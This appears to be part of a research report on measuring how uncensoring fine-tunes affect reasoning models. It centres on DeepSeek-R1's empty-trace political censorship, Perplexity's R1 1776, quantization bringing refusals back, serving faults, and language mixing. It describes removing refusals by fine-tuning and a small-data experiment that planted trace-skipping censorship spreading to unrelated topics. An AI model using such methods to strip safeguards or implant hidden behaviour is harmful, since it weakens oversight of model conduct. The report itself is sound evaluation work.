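The same weights can score very differently on a benchmark depending on the mode. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 256 tokens, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on all 1,319 GSM8K problems with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. In thinking mode, 98.6% of responses reached the limit, and the few that finished were all correct. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, where thinking responses averaged 744 tokens and direct answers averaged 153.

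A tester might compare the original Qwen3-8B, which has thinking on by default, with a modified version whose maker turned thinking off in the template. At 256 tokens, the modified version could appear to gain 69.5 points even if the edit itself changed nothing. If thinking were instead off in the original and on in the modified version, a harmless edit would appear to cause a large drop in score.

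The direction of the error also depends on the task. Turning thinking off lowers Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by about 46 points when the model has enough tokens to finish. *Sanzaru* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, in a cooperative bomb-defusal game. The model succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. An uncensored version with thinking turned off by mistake could therefore look better than the original on school mathematics and much worse on harder tasks.

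Using the default settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because they can vary within one model family. The main Qwen3.5 model thinks by default, but the small Qwen3.5 models have reasoning off by default, according to instructions quoted in *Enabling or disabling reasoning (default is disabled)*, a forum post about a repackaged Qwen3.5-9B. A comparison across sizes could therefore test the small models with reasoning off and the large ones with it on.

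Two ways of turning thinking off may also give different results. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the official setting with a thinking prompt followed by an empty trace. The two methods produce the same prompt text in Qwen3.5, but not in Qwen3.8-27B, whose thinking prompt also contains a line that sets the level of effort, or in Gemma 4, which has its own thinking flag. Those two models and a related Gemma model were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on questions about images and video with the empty trace than with the official setting.

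A tester can rule out such errors by saving the exact text each model receives and counting the responses that contain a non-empty trace. The count matters even when the settings match, because most of the Gemma 4 12B versions described earlier wrote long traces on harmful requests although thinking was turned off.

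## R1 1776: removing political censorship by fine-tuning, and the question of language mixing

On questions that are politically sensitive in China, the original DeepSeek-R1 often skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer, so a trace can be empty even without an edit or a wrong setting. R1 1776 is a version of the full 671-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to answer such questions. The AI search company Perplexity released it on February 18, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. Perplexity had to restore reasoning on these topics without harming it elsewhere.

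### Empty traces on political questions

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors and that three other models don't treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favorable to China and refused the other 2.7%, with an empty trace in both cases. A test that counted only outright refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of these cases. The researchers included the empty trace in their definition of censorship, so these figures can't show how often R1 reasons first and then refuses.

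R1's censorship depends partly on the form of the request. Naseh and colleagues asked it 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored every question on 66 of them. But it summarized and translated articles on sensitive topics with no sign of censorship.

R1's censorship can also spoil its answers to questions that are only partly political. eWeek describes a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 gave a canned answer about Taiwan, while R1 1776 analyzed the effects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also notes that R1 can drop its step-by-step reasoning when a sensitive sub-question appears.

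Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, compared how distilled DeepSeek-R1 models responded to 500 harmless, 513 harmful and 1,455 politically sensitive prompts. The table shows how often each model skipped its reasoning.

| Distilled model | Harmless | Harmful | Politically sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

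Between 95% and 99% of the refusals on sensitive prompts had an empty reasoning trace. On another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, the model also skipped its reasoning but answered without a refusal phrase, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of refusals had empty traces. But only 60% of the responses with empty traces were refusals, which implies that about 64% of non-refusals had empty traces too. Some of these non-refusals were brief answers to harmless questions, and others were longer and followed the official Chinese position.

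Skipping the trace rarely causes a refusal by itself. Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless requests that the model normally answers, and the model refused three, including a question about types of tea. They also report that the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the next word was 3.4 times as large after an empty trace. They interpret this as a higher chance of refusal, but that follows only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both cases.

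Naseh and colleagues got a very different result when they tested the distilled models, with all six censoring between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. Different prompts alone are unlikely to explain such a gap, but the conversation template might. DeepSeek had noticed that its models sometimes skip thinking and recommended a fixed opening for the trace to prevent it. Cyberey and Evans ran the models without that opening. If Naseh and colleagues' software included it, empty traces would have been rare regardless of the question.

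### How Perplexity restored the reasoning

DeepLearning.AI's news article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the procedure. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity discarded prompts with personal information, produced factual answers to the rest with reasoning traces in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on them. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company didn't disclose where the answers and traces came from. It is therefore unclear whether R1 trained on its own reasoning, as the Gemma 4 12B adapters did with little damage, or on another model's imitation of it.

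The traces were probably essential. Naseh and colleagues instead added censorship, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, which had empty traces. With all 30, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. As the number of censored examples rose, it also answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning. If 30 examples in about a thousand can make a model skip reasoning on unrelated subjects, 40,000 uncensored answers without traces might have taught R1 to do so far more widely, which is the risk described earlier for Qwen3.

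The change barely showed in benchmark scores. On MATH-500, the model trained without censored examples scored 84.6%, and the six versions trained with them scored 80.0% to 82.8%. Each gap is less than two standard errors, and all six comparisons share one baseline, whose score may be slightly high by chance. Scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond mostly stayed level or rose.

### What the claim of preserved reasoning rests on

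*R1 1776*, Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, describes a censorship test with over 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each response was evasive or overly sanitized. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the original model censored its responses to about 85% of the sensitive prompts, and R1 1776 censored none.

Perplexity also ran both models on MMLU, MATH-500, AIME 2024, the reading test DROP and unnamed internal benchmarks. The scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point, except on AIME, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. Neither AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30, so each presumably averages several attempts. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the difference could have a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

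Perplexity concludes that the fine-tuning "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". Its evidence is better than what most makers of uncensored models offer, because it includes the original model's scores on the same tests, and one of those tests, AIME, requires long traces. But the evidence consists only of final scores from Perplexity's own runs. The model's page gives no token budget and no counts of empty or unfinished traces, and MMLU and DROP require much less reasoning than AIME.

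None of these tests covers the topics that the fine-tuning targeted. Naseh and colleagues compared the two models on those topics, after getting the original R1 to reason about questions it normally censors. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions, while R1 still censored 2.1%. But R1's answers seemed more accurate. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more factual 58.2% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. Both figures are at least four standard errors above an even split. In one published example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

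The judges only chose between pairs of answers, so the result doesn't show how many errors either model made. If the loss is real, the training answers may have contained mistakes, or the training may have made the model more likely to state details it hadn't learned. Naseh and colleagues also collected R1 1776's answers through Perplexity's online service, which had faults in early 2025.

### Refusals that returned at low precision

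Rager and colleagues searched for forbidden topics in two copies of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, one with 16-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy left its trace empty and gave R1's stock refusal, while the 16-bit copy reasoned and then described the protests. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's online service had been running the low-precision version, although the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

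Rounding is a possible explanation. Suppose fine-tuning moves each weight by a tenth of the gap between neighboring 8-bit values. About nine weights in ten will then round to the value they would have had without fine-tuning, and the rest will move by the whole gap. Rounding preserves the average change but makes it much noisier, which might be enough for the original behavior to return on some topics.

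This result gives some support to AEON-7's claim, in the dispute with DreamFast, that modified models are especially sensitive to compression. But it concerns refusals and skipped traces, and doesn't show whether the 8-bit copy reasoned worse when it did produce a trace.

### A serving fault that looked like damage

Soon after the release, the user sszymczyk reported in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1* that R1 1776 had lost much of its ability to reason. sszymczyk had run it on lineage-bench, a set of quizzes about family relationships. Each quiz lists ancestor and descendant relationships among a group of people and asks how two of them are related. The quizzes get harder as the number of people grows from 8 to 64.

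Perplexity later fixed its service, and the published results of *lineage-bench*, by fairydreaming, include a retest. The table gives the scores on 200 quizzes of each size.

| People in the quiz | Original R1 | R1 1776, first test | R1 1776, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 32 | 94.5% | 67.5% | 93.5% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 85.0% |

On the largest quizzes, the first score was no better than guessing among the four answers that can be correct. The traces began normally but became harder to follow as they went on, with stray capital letters, missing spaces between words, misspellings and switches into Spanish.

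A Perplexity engineer first suspected that the token budget was too small, but sszymczyk replied that no output had exceeded 10,000 of the 16,384 tokens allowed. After seeing an example, the engineer confirmed a fault in the system that served the model to users. A separate installation that Perplexity knew to be working scored 77.5% on 40 of the largest quizzes, about the same as the original R1. In the retest, R1 1776 scored 7 points above the original on quizzes of that size, a difference of less than twice the standard error. sszymczyk also found almost no difference between the two models on quizzes with 128 people.

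The first results looked like damage from uncensoring. Short problems were unaffected, long ones failed, and the text deteriorated as the trace went on. Running R1 1776 on a second system revealed the real cause. Comparing it with the original R1 had not, because the two models ran on different systems.

In the discussion, Perplexity didn't explain the fault. Low precision could have contributed, but the quiz scores had recovered by early March, about a month before Rager and colleagues say the refusal problem ended.

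The serving system affects unmodified R1's traces too. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated an earlier experiment on how readable R1's traces are on GPQA questions, changing only the company that served the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the earlier experiment. Both companies apparently ran the model at 8-bit precision, so precision alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

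### Language mixing in the original models

DeepSeek added a language reward to R1's training after R1-Zero had mixed languages. Fine-tuning or refusal ablation could weaken the effect of that reward, but I found no measurements comparing the rate of language mixing in an uncensored model with that in its original, for either R1 derivatives or Qwen models.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured language-mixing rates for unmodified models in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They ran the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and English and counted each switch between the two languages, ignoring formulas.

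| Unmodified model | Chinese problems with a switch | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The last two are earlier reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Mixed traces are therefore normal for all these models on Chinese problems but would be unusual on English ones. Most of the mixing is also slight. In R1's responses to Chinese problems, only 0.38% of the tokens were in the other language.

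R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1 in this test, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they used greedy decoding, which would mean that decoding settings can reverse a comparison between two models.

Language mixing is not always a fault. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English on Chinese MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points. On problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found no significant link between the density of language switching and accuracy, but switching in bursts was associated with worse results.

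### What the anecdotes can't separate

In *bad performance*, a Hugging Face discussion of an edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one user complains about the model's German. Someone replies that the cause is the underlying model's focus on English and Chinese, and that the edit used only English prompts. Another user reports that an 8-bit copy answered without thinking when asked in Chinese about getting around China's internet restrictions. Neither user shows the original model's response.

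The second complaint may be unrelated to the edit, since the unmodified model skipped its reasoning on about three-quarters of Cyberey and Evans's sensitive prompts. Low precision could also be the cause, given what happened to the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. Random sampling could also produce one odd response from a model that usually behaves well. The Spanish words in R1 1776's traces are a better-documented case of language mixing in an uncensored model, and they came from the serving fault.

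Editing a model could still change the language of its traces. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical reasoning. When asked to reason in French, Afrikaans or Swahili, the model typically wrote a few coherent sentences in that language and then switched to English. Its accuracy was 15.6% or lower in all three languages. Uncensoring a model by fine-tuning it on mostly English traces might have a similar effect, though Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training was much more specialized.

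### How to measure the effect of uncensoring

The controlled comparison proposed earlier for loops in Qwen 27B would also work here, using problems in several languages and running both models on the same serving system. Repeating it at low precision would show whether compression changes the result. The problems must be equally difficult in every comparison, because *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models keep to the requested language less well as tasks get harder.

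A count of language switches should leave out formulas, code and quoted names. It should report switches per thousand tokens as well as the share of traces with any switch, since a longer trace has more chances for one. Li and colleagues found that even this rate rises slightly with length, so it is fairest to compare traces of similar length. Their method tells Chinese from English by the characters, so it would not have detected the Spanish in R1 1776's traces. Detecting switches between languages that share an alphabet requires a program that identifies the language of each phrase.

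On Chinese problems, detecting a rise in mixed-language traces from R1's 27% to 37% would usually take about 340 problems per model. On English problems, fewer mixed traces would be enough to show a difference. R1 produced none in 500 problems, so six from the edited version in as many problems would be hard to attribute to chance.
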